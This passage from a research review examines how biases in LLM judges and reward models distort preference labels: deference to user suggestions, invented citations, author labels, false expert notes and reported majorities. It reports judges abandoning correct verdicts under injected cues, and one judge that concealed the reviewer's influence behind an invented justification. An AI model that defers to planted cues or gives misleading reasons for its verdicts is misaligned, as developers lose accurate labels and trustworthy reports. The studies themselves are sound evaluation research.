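Accuracy on ordinary pairs would have been a poor guide to how often agreeable wording misleads a model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was slightly more accurate than Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B before the rewriting (85.8% to 84.4%), but agreeable wording misleads it more often.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

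The first kind of bias is accepting a false claim that the user makes. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They scored answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the endorsement below a correction that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

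The 95% overstates the pull of agreement. A model had produced 4,096 endorsements of each misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. The brief corrections were written by people, who gave no details. A reward model with no interest in agreement might well prefer the fuller answer. The 45% is more telling, since both answers gave reasons, although only the endorsement had gone through that selection. (Crowdworkers who compared the endorsements with the explained corrections also did worse as the misconceptions got harder.)

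In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) give five reward models multiple-choice questions, adding a line in which the user writes "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. The assistant's replies in their template are equally plain, so there is no praise or eloquence to reward. To measure how often the user's suggestion shifts a reward model away from the right option, they keep only the questions on which the model scored that option highest before the suggestion was added.

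Across all the questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a wrong suggestion 24% of the time, Skywork-Llama-8B 31%, the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B 43%, a model from the Allen Institute for AI 58%, and an older model, DeBERTa, 63%. In the table below, the first number in each cell is this cave rate. The second is the help rate, which is the share of questions the model got wrong by itself but got right when the user made a correct suggestion.

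| Reward model | GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (facts with tempting wrong options) | BIG-bench (mixed reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 / 61.1 | 55.3 / 27.8 | 58.4 / 43.9 | 68.7 / 41.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 / 69.1 | 34.6 / 35.5 | 33.6 / 18.6 | 54.5 / 65.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 / 35.3 | 21.9 / 45.2 | 19.5 / 36.9 | 36.5 / 57.0 |
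| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 / 96.3 | 50.0 / 82.6 | 26.5 / 70.1 | 55.4 / 78.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 / 50.2 | 23.9 / 43.4 | 11.7 / 27.3 | 30.5 / 35.9 |

The user's stated opinion swayed four of the five models most on school mathematics. One possible reason is that a reward model scores an answer in a single pass, without working the problem out, and an answer that is only a number gives it little to check.

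The cave rates probably include some cases in which a model had only guessed the answer, so it was reasonable to take a hint. Fein and colleagues keep the questions that a model "knows", but a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and those questions pass the filter too. This problem applies most to DeBERTa, which did no better than chance in another of their tests, choosing between right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. It applies much less to the 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which chose correctly 75% and 85% of the time in that test.

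When a model already had the right answer and the user suggested the same one, it should always have agreed. The Allen Institute's model agreed 99.6% of the time and Skywork-Qwen-8B 96%, but Skywork-Llama-8B agreed only 89% of the time and DeBERTa 60%. Some of the last two models' switches to a user's wrong answer must therefore come from the way any extra sentence disturbs their scores. DeBERTa agreed at nearly the same rate whether the user was right (60%) or wrong (63%), so it seems to respond to the suggestion without weighing it against anything.

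Whether deferring to users improves a judge's labels depends on how often the users are right. Suppose the Allen Institute's model gets 80% of questions like those in MMLU right by itself, and users suggest the right answer a fraction $p$ of the time. Their suggestions correct $0.20 \times 0.826 \times p$ of all verdicts and spoil $0.80 \times 0.50 \times (1-p)$. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.71, so the model's habit of following users improves its labels if $p$ is higher than that and degrades them if it is lower. The habit is also hard to remove without losing its benefit. When Fein and colleagues tried to erase the signal for agreement inside the reward models, help rates usually fell too.

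JudgeBiasBench includes three of the same reward models. Agreeable wording reversed 10.5% of correct verdicts for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 13.7% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 19.8% for the Allen Institute's model. In the other test, wrong suggestions from a user swayed them 24%, 31% and 58% of the time. The models rank in the same order, and the rates are two to three times as high. The ratio doesn't mean much because the tests differ in too many ways, with one using full answers to everyday requests and the other plain answers to exam questions. But treating the JudgeBiasBench figures as the size of agreement bias in general would probably underestimate how often these models are swayed when a user states a view.

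### Leniency toward any speaker

A judge may accept a user's claim only because it accepts most claims. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) come close to measuring this tendency in *From Fact to Judgment*. They asked five small models to assess a right and a wrong answer to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. In one version, the model judged whether a statement was correct. In the other, it read a dialogue in which Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 answered it, then judged whether Speaker 2 was correct. Neither speaker is the user giving the model its task, so a model that accepts Speaker 2's answer is not agreeing with its user, although the paper describes some of its results as sycophancy.

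| Model | Accepts right answers: statement → speaker (%) | Rejects wrong answers: statement → speaker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2 → 75.1 | 80.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6 → 75.4 | 90.4 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 → 84.4 | 75.9 → 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 79.7 → 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 → 25.7 | 83.5 → 85.5 |

With the dialogue, the first three models accepted more answers, both right and wrong. GPT-4o mini accepted 40% of the statements and 54% of the speakers, when half of each were right. Its overall accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.2%, and Mistral's rose from 73.5% to 77.0%. Sycophancy is an odd name for this change, because both models had been rejecting too many true statements and the dialogue brought their acceptance rates closer to 50%. Part of the change may come from the wording. The factual version asks the model to endorse a sentence of the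 form "The correct answer to ... is ...", and a careful reader could reject that sentence while still thinking that a speaker who gave the answer was right. Llama 3.1 8B accepted slightly fewer answers with the dialogue, so the direction of the change depends on the model.

A judge's instructions can also make it lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a Llama 3.1 8B judge decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The prompt contained four worked examples, each ending in a verdict of yes or no. When one or two of the verdicts were yes, the judge accepted between 55% and 58% of the answers on one dataset, close to the 56.5% that human annotators accepted. When three were yes, it accepted 86%, wrongly accepting 66 answers and wrongly rejecting 7. Examples that leaned toward no did not make the judge similarly strict.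 On a second dataset, the judge accepted 83.0% of answers when the examples leaned toward yes, while people accepted 63.5%.

The judge's approvals rose by 20 to 30 points even though no user stated an opinion in these prompts. The size of the rise is uncertain because only one set of examples leaned toward yes, and that set also had a different mix of questions. Counting how often this judge approved of answers that agreed with the user would have made it look very sycophantic. A study can avoid this mistake by also including answers that don't agree with the user and checking whether the judge approves of them just as readily. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only about a quarter of the statements in the experiment by Rabbani and colleagues, so leniency seems to depend on the prompt at least as much as on the model.

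### Replying to a user and comparing two answers

A model may reject a bad argument in one role and accept it in another. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. A model answered a question and explained its reasoning. The researchers then showed it the reasoning of another model that had given a different answer, in one of two ways. In the conversational version, this reasoning was the user's next message. In the judging version, the first model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt, with neither attributed to a user, and chose the more accurate one. The researchers picked the questions so that about half of the original answers were right.

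When the original answer was right, the models abandoned it 45% of the time on average in conversation and 31% of the time as judges. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 23.5% and 13.4%, and for Llama 3.3 70B they were 80.3% and 43.4%. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini abandoned correct answers more often as a judge (35.7%) than in conversation (26.8%).

The 31% is the rate at which these models misjudge a plausible wrong argument. It can't be agreement bias, because the judging version contains no user to agree with. Only the additional 14 points in conversation can come from the role. The models also dropped wrong answers more often in conversation, by about 11 points, so the role mostly made them more willing to accept a challenge, whether or not it was sound. As judges, the models were slightly better at distinguishing sound challenges from unsound ones.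 They gave up wrong answers 24.6 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 21.1 in conversation.

Tone mattered more than role. When the user's message said only that the answer should be C, without giving reasons, the models adopted C 84.5% of the time and abandoned 76% of their correct answers. A neutral message that gave the same answer without reasons and asked the model to assess it succeeded only 24% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because the models took "The answer should be C" as an instruction to follow rather than an opinion.

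Models acting as judges also change their verdicts when someone disputes them. After each correct verdict, Rabbani and colleagues told their models, "The previous answer is incorrect. Reevaluate." Accuracy fell sharply for every model, and Llama 3.1 8B then judged only 0.1% of the true statements correctly. Ordinary labelling pipelines don't dispute the judge's verdicts, so they avoid this particular failure.

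### What the labeller reads

A prompted judge that labels preference data sees both answers at once, as in the judging version of Kim and Khashabi's experiment, which should help most models. But it also sees the user's message, which their judges did not have. If the user has written "I think the answer is C" and one of the candidates says C, the message still reveals which answer the user would like to hear.

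A reward model is more exposed to the user's stated opinion than a prompted judge is. It scores each answer separately, and its input has the same form as a chat in which the assistant has just replied to the user. Fein and colleagues found high cave rates in reward models, but they didn't run the same test on prompted judges, so their results can't show that this setup is the cause.

A fair test would give one prompted judge the same two answers four times, varying whether the user states an opinion and whether the judge sees the answers together or scores them one at a time. If the user's opinion moved the verdicts less when the answers appeared together, developers would have reason to prefer comparisons to single scores. Kim and Khashabi's results make that outcome likely for most models, but their experiment changed the model's role and the user's presence at the same time, so it cannot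 separate the effects of the two.

Long conversations are the most worrying case. Preference data often includes earlier turns, and in some of these the user has told the assistant that it was wrong. The judge then compares a reply that gives in with one that keeps the original answer. The user isn't challenging the judge, but the judge reads the same casual, confident challenge that made Kim and Khashabi's models drop three quarters of their correct answers, and its label determines whether the next model learns to give in too.

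## Judges and claimed expertise

A user who writes "I'm a pharmacist, and that dose is too low" gives the judge an opinion and a reason to trust it. Studies of agreement bias vary the opinion but rarely the credentials. Most tests of authority bias put the claim of expertise outside the user's message, by adding a citation to an answer, labeling an answer with its supposed author, or telling the judge what an expert has concluded.

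### Which marks of authority reach the judge

Citations are common in preference data, because language models often support answers about medicine, law or history with references, some of them invented.

Author labels are rarer, because a labelling prompt normally gives the candidates neutral names such as "Response 1" and "Response 2". The prompt contains information about an author only if an answer mentions one ("speaking as a lawyer") or if the developer leaves the models' names in.

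The usual prompt for comparing two answers doesn't include an expert's verdict either, but a judge evaluating an AI agent's work may well receive one. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, point out that these judges usually get context about the agent's run, such as a human reviewer's note or the result of a cheaper first screening.

Users often state their credentials, but few studies directly test how these affect a judge's choice. CALM and JudgeBiasBench put authority cues in the answers, and in the reward-model tests by Fein and colleagues, users say only what they think the answer is.

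A direct test would also have to account for how credentials change what a good answer is, since a pharmacist may need more technical detail than a patient. Suppose a judge picks the answer recommending a higher dose 30% of the time when a pharmacist asks without giving an opinion, and 50% of the time when the pharmacist says the dose is too low. For a patient, the same remark raises the share from 30% to 40%. The remark adds 20 points when it comes from the pharmacist and 10 when it comes from the patient, so the effect of the credentials is the extra 10 points. That effect would count as bias if the judge could have checked the dose. Without such a test, the evidence on users' credentials is indirect.

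### Invented citations

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested six judges with CALM and found that fake citations made most of them less consistent. ChatGPT kept 66.2% of its verdicts after the researchers attached an invented source to an answer, compared with 90.6% when they only repeated the prompt. GPT-4o kept 78.7% with the citation and 92.5% on repetition. Claude 3.5 was the steadiest with the citation, keeping 86.5%, compared with 91.5% on repetition. Across the six judges, between 86% and 93% of verdicts stayed the same on repetition. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did. Ye and colleagues suggest that web addresses interfere less because they are short and familiar to the models.

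A robustness rate doesn't show the direction of the changes, so these figures don't establish that judges trust citations, although people usually read them that way. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation could have produced the same numbers.

JudgeBiasBench does record the direction in which verdicts change. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the worse answer attributes a false claim about decimals to an invented book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed 28.2% of its correct verdicts, or about 72 of 254, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 3.1%, or about 10 of 321. Among the other prompted judges, o4-mini reversed 5.6%, DeepSeek-R1 10.6% and Qwen3-8B 12.9%. Two recent Skywork reward models reversed about 3.5% each, and an Allen Institute reward model reversed 9.8%.

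For most of these judges, citations overturned fewer correct verdicts than agreeable wording did. The effect of citations on the strongest judges may be no more than a side effect of rewriting. For Claude and both Skywork models, invented references overturned fewer correct verdicts than a cheerful tone did.

However, the citation in this benchmark always supports the worse answer, so Claude's 3.1% could mean that it ignores citations or distrusts them. The October 2026 rerun of CALM by Lukassen and colleagues makes distrust the more likely explanation for newer models. They tested 150 pairs, adding newly written citations to one answer and then to the other. The last column of the table below averages the two placements. A judge that ignored citations would choose the answer with the citation exactly half the time.

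| Judge | Correct, no citation (%) | Correct, citation on worse answer (%) | Correct, citation on better answer (%) | Verdicts for the answer with the citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 75 | 48 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 94 | 27 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71 | 90 | 35 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 87 | 35 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 89 | 30 | 21 |
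| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 88 | 31 | 22 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, still favours citations. All five 2026 models penalise them so heavily that their verdicts are easier to predict from which answer has the citation than from which answer is better. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the answer without a citation about 83% of the time and the better answer only about 60% of the time.

Newer models do not fully explain the reversal, because GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study. GPT-4o may already have been penalising citations then, which the robustness rate would not have shown. The new citations also match the answers they accompany, unlike most of those in CALM's released data, so GPT-4o may react to them differently.

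The penalty may not be a bias. One of the new citations describes a 1994 interview in which Nelson Mandela reflects on the answer to a puzzle about a bird leaving its nest. A judge that recognises this as a fabrication has a good reason to mark the answer down, because the citation adds a falsehood. In that case the citation is not a cue, since it lowers the answer's quality. The pattern across formats fits this reading, because an invented quotation makes a more specific false claim than an invented web address does. When the citation was on the better answer, the median 2026 judge kept 59% of its verdicts with a quotation, 60% with a book and 69% with a web address.

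Only a test with real citations would show whether the judges mark those down as well. If they do, their labels penalize answers that a reader could verify. Uncertainty scores would be a poor safeguard, because adding a citation to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts from typed decision models.

### Labels that name the author

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether judges respond to an author's supposed identity. The researchers took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark, all written by people. Below each pair, the researchers added a sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text, then chose again with the labels swapped.

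When the first explanation was labeled as an expert's and the second as from "an unknown source", GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 44% of the time, a shift of 18 points. The shift was 7 points for human against unknown, and 4 points each for human against language model and language model against unknown. The researchers conclude that judges rank authors in the order expert, human, language model, unknown.

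Parts of this ranking have weak support. The expert label appeared only in GPT-4o's judgments of explanations and only against "unknown", so its lead over "human" is inferred from two separate comparisons. A shift of four verdicts in 100 is weak evidence. Even if only four verdicts changed and all went the same way, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The ranking of language models above unknown sources rests on four such small shifts, although all point in the same direction.

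The preference for human authors is clearer in the stories, where it shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22 when the alternative was a language model. The author's identity can influence a judgment of literary merit more than a judgment of an explanation, which the judge can check against what it knows.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the design to six judges and more labels. On the stories, all six preferred "human" to "language model", by between 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated had larger effects. They shifted the story choices of Qwen3-235B by 74 points and those of Claude 3 Haiku by 65, but those of GPT-4o by only 8. (The second study repeats the figures of 18 and 7 points for GPT-4o, apparently from the same run, so they do not count as a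 replication.)

The judges responded most to labels that suggest competence, either directly or through a proxy such as a recent date. Labels giving the author's gender produced shifts of at most 6 points, with no consistent direction, so the judges weren't merely reacting to the presence of an extra sentence.

All these judges are from 2025 or earlier. The nearest evidence on newer ones comes from another part of the CALM rerun, in which Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to a strong model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer to an old one, such as Mistral-7B. The names changed 1% to 6% of the verdicts of the five 2026 language-model judges beyond what chance would explain, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15% and 21% for two typed decision models. The prompt told every judge not to favour certain names, so the newer models may be unaffected by reputation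 or may be better at following that instruction. Nobody tested these judges with the expert label.

### An expert's verdict passed to the judge

An expert's verdict should matter less to a judge that can check the facts. Brown and colleagues tested this with judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed its task. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They were tested on five sets of tasks, and automatic tests supplied the correct answers.

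Each judge evaluated a run three times, and the majority verdict counted as its original verdict. The researchers then added a note to the judge's instructions saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The judge evaluated the run three more times. If the original verdict was right, the note was false, and following it was a mistake.

The false note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. For Sonnet, the average over all five sets was 18%. When its original verdict was wrong and the note was right, Sonnet changed its verdict 30% of the time. The difference between the two rates is small for a judge that could inspect the evidence. The researchers estimate that only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation.

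In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it again confirmed all 200 but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the run.

The two Claude models typically failed by reaching the right conclusion and then overriding it. Brown and colleagues had three language-model evaluators, one of them Opus, compare the judge's behaviour with and without the note. The evaluators found this failure in 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. In the remaining cases, the judge invented a reason to agree with the expert or stopped investigating too soon. Those two failures were more common in Qwen and GPT-OSS.

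The Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer. These correlations were modest, at 0.21 and 0.23, and the correlations for the other two judges were negative. Brown and colleagues read the Claude result as evidence that investigating harder doesn't protect a judge. But difficult cases could produce the same pattern even if investigation helps, because they take more steps and leave a judge less certain.

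The expert's standing explains only part of the effect. In a separate experiment, Sonnet read notes asserting that failed runs contained particular errors, then listed the errors in those runs. Notes attributed to a domain expert added the most errors to its list and notes attributed to an earlier model judge added the fewest, but every source had a substantial effect. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. In the original task, even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten. Almost any stated conclusion influences the judge, and claimed expertise and confident wording increase that influence.

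### Whether the stated reasons reveal the influence

Studies disagree about whether a developer could find authority bias by reading the explanations that many prompted judges give for their choices. Ye and colleagues call authority bias "explicit", because in their case studies the judge openly favoured answers with citations, including fake ones. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues found that neither of the two judges they tested mentioned an author label in any of its explanations.

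That zero is informative only if the labels affected more than a few verdicts, since an explanation need not mention a label that made no difference. GPT-4o's 18-point shift means that swapping the expert and unknown labels reversed its choice in at least 18 pairs. In each of those pairs, the labels must have decided at least one of the two verdicts, so accurate explanations would have mentioned them in at least 18 of the 200 cases.

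In the study of six judges, four seldom mentioned any label, but Gemma and Qwen mentioned some labels often. The table shows the percentage of their explanations that mentioned each kind of label.

| Label | Gemma 3 27B: factual answers | Gemma 3 27B: stories | Qwen3-235B: factual answers | Qwen3-235B: stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or language model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Educated or uneducated author | 58 | 6.5 | 76 | 13 |
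| Written in 2025 or 1950 | 46 | 0 | 57 | 5 |
| Black or white author | 25 | 1 | 46 | 4 |

How often a judge mentions a label is a poor guide to how much the label affects its choices. On the stories, the education labels shifted Qwen's choices by 74 points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned them. On the factual answers, swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points, but 46% of its explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity. Marioriyad and colleagues count any explicit reference to a label, so a mention that dismisses the label would also count.

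The type of cue probably explains some of the disagreement with CALM. A citation is part of the answer, so a judge can praise it as it would praise a clear example. An author label describes only who wrote the answer, and in the label studies the judge was told to consider correctness and clarity when comparing explanations. Saying that an answer won because a human wrote it would show that the judge had ignored those instructions.

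But the distinction between citations and labels cannot explain the differences within the table. All those labels appear in the same place in the prompt, yet Qwen mentioned the author's education 38 times as often as whether the author was human. The kind of text also matters, since both judges mentioned the education, date and ethnicity labels far less when comparing stories.

The prompts also differ in order, which could affect whether judges' explanations mention trusting a citation or label. In CALM, the judge writes a short explanation before its verdict, whereas in the label studies it gives its answer first, so the reason that follows cannot have contributed to the choice. Nobody has tested citations and author labels with the same prompt, which would show how much the order matters. The evidence from CALM also consists of selected cases, so it shows that judges' explanations sometimes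 mention trusting a citation, but not how often.

Judges deferred to expert verdicts, sometimes openly and sometimes without disclosing it. In the database case, Sonnet's deference was explicit. In another case reported by Brown and colleagues, the judge had to score a text-editing script that used three short command sequences called macros. Its working included a guess that the earlier reviewer had objected to two trivial macros, and a note that the script nevertheless met every stated requirement. The final explanation didn't mention the reviewer. It justified lowering the score from 100 to 88 on the grounds that the macros did not satisfy "the spirit" of the task, which was not a stated requirement. Someone who read only that explanation would have attributed the lower score to a strict and debatable standard.

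A developer who audits preference labels by searching judges' explanations for words such as "expert" or "citation" would therefore catch some biased verdicts, miss many others, and flag some that the authority cue never affected. Reward models and typed decision models write no explanations to search. Searching the judge's input is a more reliable way to find the cues themselves. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for possible biases in judging prompts, each identified the authority cue 84% of the time.

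An answer can contain a cue of expertise, such as a citation, without the cue changing the judge's verdict. To test whether it did, the developer has to rerun a sample of labelled pairs with the citation removed or moved to the other answer, and allow for verdicts that change by chance. This takes only a few extra judgments per pair and works even if the judge gives verdicts without explanations.

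## Judges and reported majorities

The standard test of bandwagon bias adds one sentence to the judge's prompt, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", and checks whether the verdict changes. The answers stay the same, so the test avoids the accidental rewriting that makes agreement and authority bias harder to measure.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, devised the test for the CoBBLEr benchmark. They had 16 language models compare answers to 50 questions, showed each pair in both orders, and claimed in the prompt that 85% of people believed one answer was better. On their scale, a judge that chose at random would follow the majority 25% of the time. Ten of the 16 models followed it more than 70% of the time, including ChatGPT at 86%, while GPT-4 scored zero.

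In one control on these long-obsolete models, Koo and colleagues changed the line to say that 0% of people preferred the named answer. ChatGPT's score fell from 86% to zero, so the number evidently affected its choices. The score of Vicuna, a small open model, fell only from 81% to 79%. Vicuna seems to have favoured whichever answer the line named, regardless of what the line said about it.

### CALM's results with the noise removed

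Ye and colleagues used the same kind of line in CALM in 2024, with stated majorities of 60% to 90%. The table shows the percentage of verdicts each judge kept. The third column comes from another CALM test, which adds an irrelevant remark, such as that one of the assistants loves eating pasta. The last column, the excess, shows how much lower the percentage is with the majority line than with a plain repeat.

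| Judge | Prompt repeated | Irrelevant remark added | Majority reported | Excess for the majority (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 30.5 |
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 21.8 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 69.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 13.4 |

The excess is a cautious estimate, because a random change can undo a change that the cue caused. Lukassen and colleagues work out by how much. Suppose the cue alone would change a share $q$ of verdicts, and chance independently changes a share $r$. A verdict ends up different only if exactly one of the two acts on it, so the share of changed verdicts is

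$$q(1-r) + (1-q)r$$

Subtracting $r$, the share of verdicts that a plain repeat would change, leaves $q(1-2r)$. For Claude 3.5, $r$ is 0.085, so an excess of 30.5 points implies that the majority line alone would have changed about 37% of its verdicts.

GPT-4o's 13 points look like a moderate bandwagon bias until one compares them with the irrelevant remark, which had the same effect. An extra sentence about one of the assistants was apparently enough to unsettle GPT-4o, and the majority added nothing. ChatGPT's results were similar. For Claude 3.5, though, the irrelevant remark accounts for less than 4 of the 30 points. (The comparison is imperfect, since CALM used 439 questions for the remark and only 150 of them for the majority.)

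When Ye and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 to look for possible biases in judging prompts, it identified the majority claim 92% of the time. This did not stop it from following the majority when it gave verdicts.

A judge's response to majorities poorly predicts its response to other cues. In CALM, fake citations affected Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo least, but both were among the judges most swayed by majorities. In JudgeBiasBench, o4-mini was less affected than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a reported majority, but more affected by both agreeable wording and citations. Developers therefore have to test a judge for each of these biases separately.

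### Whether a larger majority counts for more

In CALM, the size of the stated majority hardly mattered. A line claiming 60% support changed about as many verdicts as one claiming 90%.

A judge that treated the majority as evidence would usually distinguish a large majority from a narrow one. In the earlier example of ten independent voters, a 9–1 vote for B raised the judge's probability that B is better from 30% to 92%. A 6–4 vote would raise it only to 49%, so the judge should keep its verdict for A. The flat response in CALM suggests that the judges reacted to the mention of a majority without weighing its size.

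Two assumptions could justify giving a 90% majority little more weight than a 60% one. The first is that thousands of people voted independently, which would make 60% support overwhelming already. But a judge working on this assumption should follow the majority nearly every time, and most of the judges in CALM kept more than two thirds of their verdicts. The second is that the reported majority is probably invented, since it comes with no source. Any majority would then count for little, whatever its size. This is harder to rule out, although it doesn't fit well with how often Claude 3.5 changed its verdict.

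The flat response may also be specific to those judges, or the test may have missed a difference of a few points because it had only 150 questions. When Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM in October 2026, a 90% majority swayed each of their eight typed decision models more than a 60% majority did.

### Newer judges and the effect of reasoning

In JudgeBiasBench, o4-mini reversed 8.8% of its correct verdicts when the majority line was added, DeepSeek-R1 15.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19.5%, Kimi-K2 22.6% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 43.6%. These rates include chance reversals, which probably inflate the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo most, because it chose the better answer only 57% of the time without the line.

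The CALM rerun subtracts chance reversals, and its line always supports the worse answer. CALM left unclear which answer the line supported. The first two columns below give the excess over chance for a reported majority and for the remark about food. The last column gives the rise, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts for the supported answer.

| Judge | Excess, majority | Excess, irrelevant remark | Shift toward the backed answer |
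|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 4 | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 2 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 1 | +9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 4 | +5 |
| Jev (typed decision model) | 20 | 5 | +22 |
| Perplexity Decider (typed decision model) | 26 | 2 | +26 |
| Clef (typed decision model) | 27 | 1 | +27 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for its excess lies above 5 points. By that rule, none of the five 2026 language-model judges has a bandwagon bias, but five of the eight typed models do. The rule is lenient for a developer who plans to train on the labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B still chose the worse answer 8 or 9 points more often when a majority backed it, and all of that shift is in one direction.

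GPT-3.5 Turbo's successors have improved on its 2024 result, but it is uncertain whether Claude has improved, because the rerun did not include Claude 3.5. GPT-4o had an excess of 3 points, down from 13 in CALM, and no net movement toward the majority. This fits the earlier suspicion that its changes in CALM were mostly instability. The newer judges also resisted the majority without being told to, since their prompt had warnings about order, length and assistants' names but not about popular opinion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy" in one explanation, raising the matter itself.

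Zhou and colleagues conclude from JudgeBiasBench as a whole that strong reasoning makes prompted judges less biased, but the evidence is weaker for reported majorities. Their three examples of reasoning judges, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had lower rates than Kimi-K2, but Claude's lead over Kimi-K2 is small enough to be due to chance. Selene, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write evaluations, had a rate of 18.6%, about the same as Claude's. In the rerun, the two judges that reasoned before answering, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had excesses of 1 and 5 points, while the three with reasoning switched off had excesses of 3 to 6 points. These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence of what reasoning contributes.

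Qwen3.8-27B and two typed models built on it are more closely matched. Qwen writes a short explanation before its verdict and has an excess of 6 points. The typed models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, give only probabilities and have excesses of 26 and 27 points. Explaining a choice might protect a judge from the majority's influence. But the typed models also had extra training and received the request in a different format, so Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell which difference matters. Running one model on the same prompts with its reasoning on and off would isolate the effect of reasoning.

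Counting reversed verdicts also misses some of the influence on typed models. With Clef, the majority line raised the average probability of the backed answer by 0.26, and some of that increase came on prompts where the verdict stayed the same. On those prompts, a developer who stores only the winner would record the same label, but one who trains on soft labels or uses the probability as a reward would pass the shift on to the new model.

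### Where a majority would reach a labelling judge

Developers have little reason to put a poll result in the judge's instructions, so the exact cue in these tests is probably rare in preference labelling. But similar claims can reach the judge in other ways.

A user might write, "Everyone knows you can see the Great Wall from the Moon." This message reports that a majority believes a claim, whereas the standard test reports that a majority prefers an answer. It also reveals the user's opinion, so a judge that prefers the caption repeating the myth may be deferring to the user, to everyone else, or to both. Reward models also receive such messages and may be swayed by them, although JudgeBiasBench leaves these models out of its bandwagon test because a statement about which of two answers people prefer doesn't suit a model that scores one answer at a time.

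An answer can itself appeal to a majority, with a phrase such as "most doctors agree". This is more worrying for training than a majority claim outside the answers, because the policy can learn to add such phrases. CoBBLEr, CALM and JudgeBiasBench all put the claim outside the answers, so their results don't measure how much such a phrase would sway a judge.

Datasets can also include real votes. ELI5, the Reddit collection that supplied half of CoBBLEr's questions, includes scores based on community votes. A developer who leaves such scores next to the answers gives the judge a reported majority that carries some information about quality.

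Finally, a developer may use a panel of judges and let them see one another's votes. Here the majority is real, but the judges' opinions are no longer independent.

### Panels and debate

A panel can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time. If they vote separately and err independently, the majority will be right 90% of the time.

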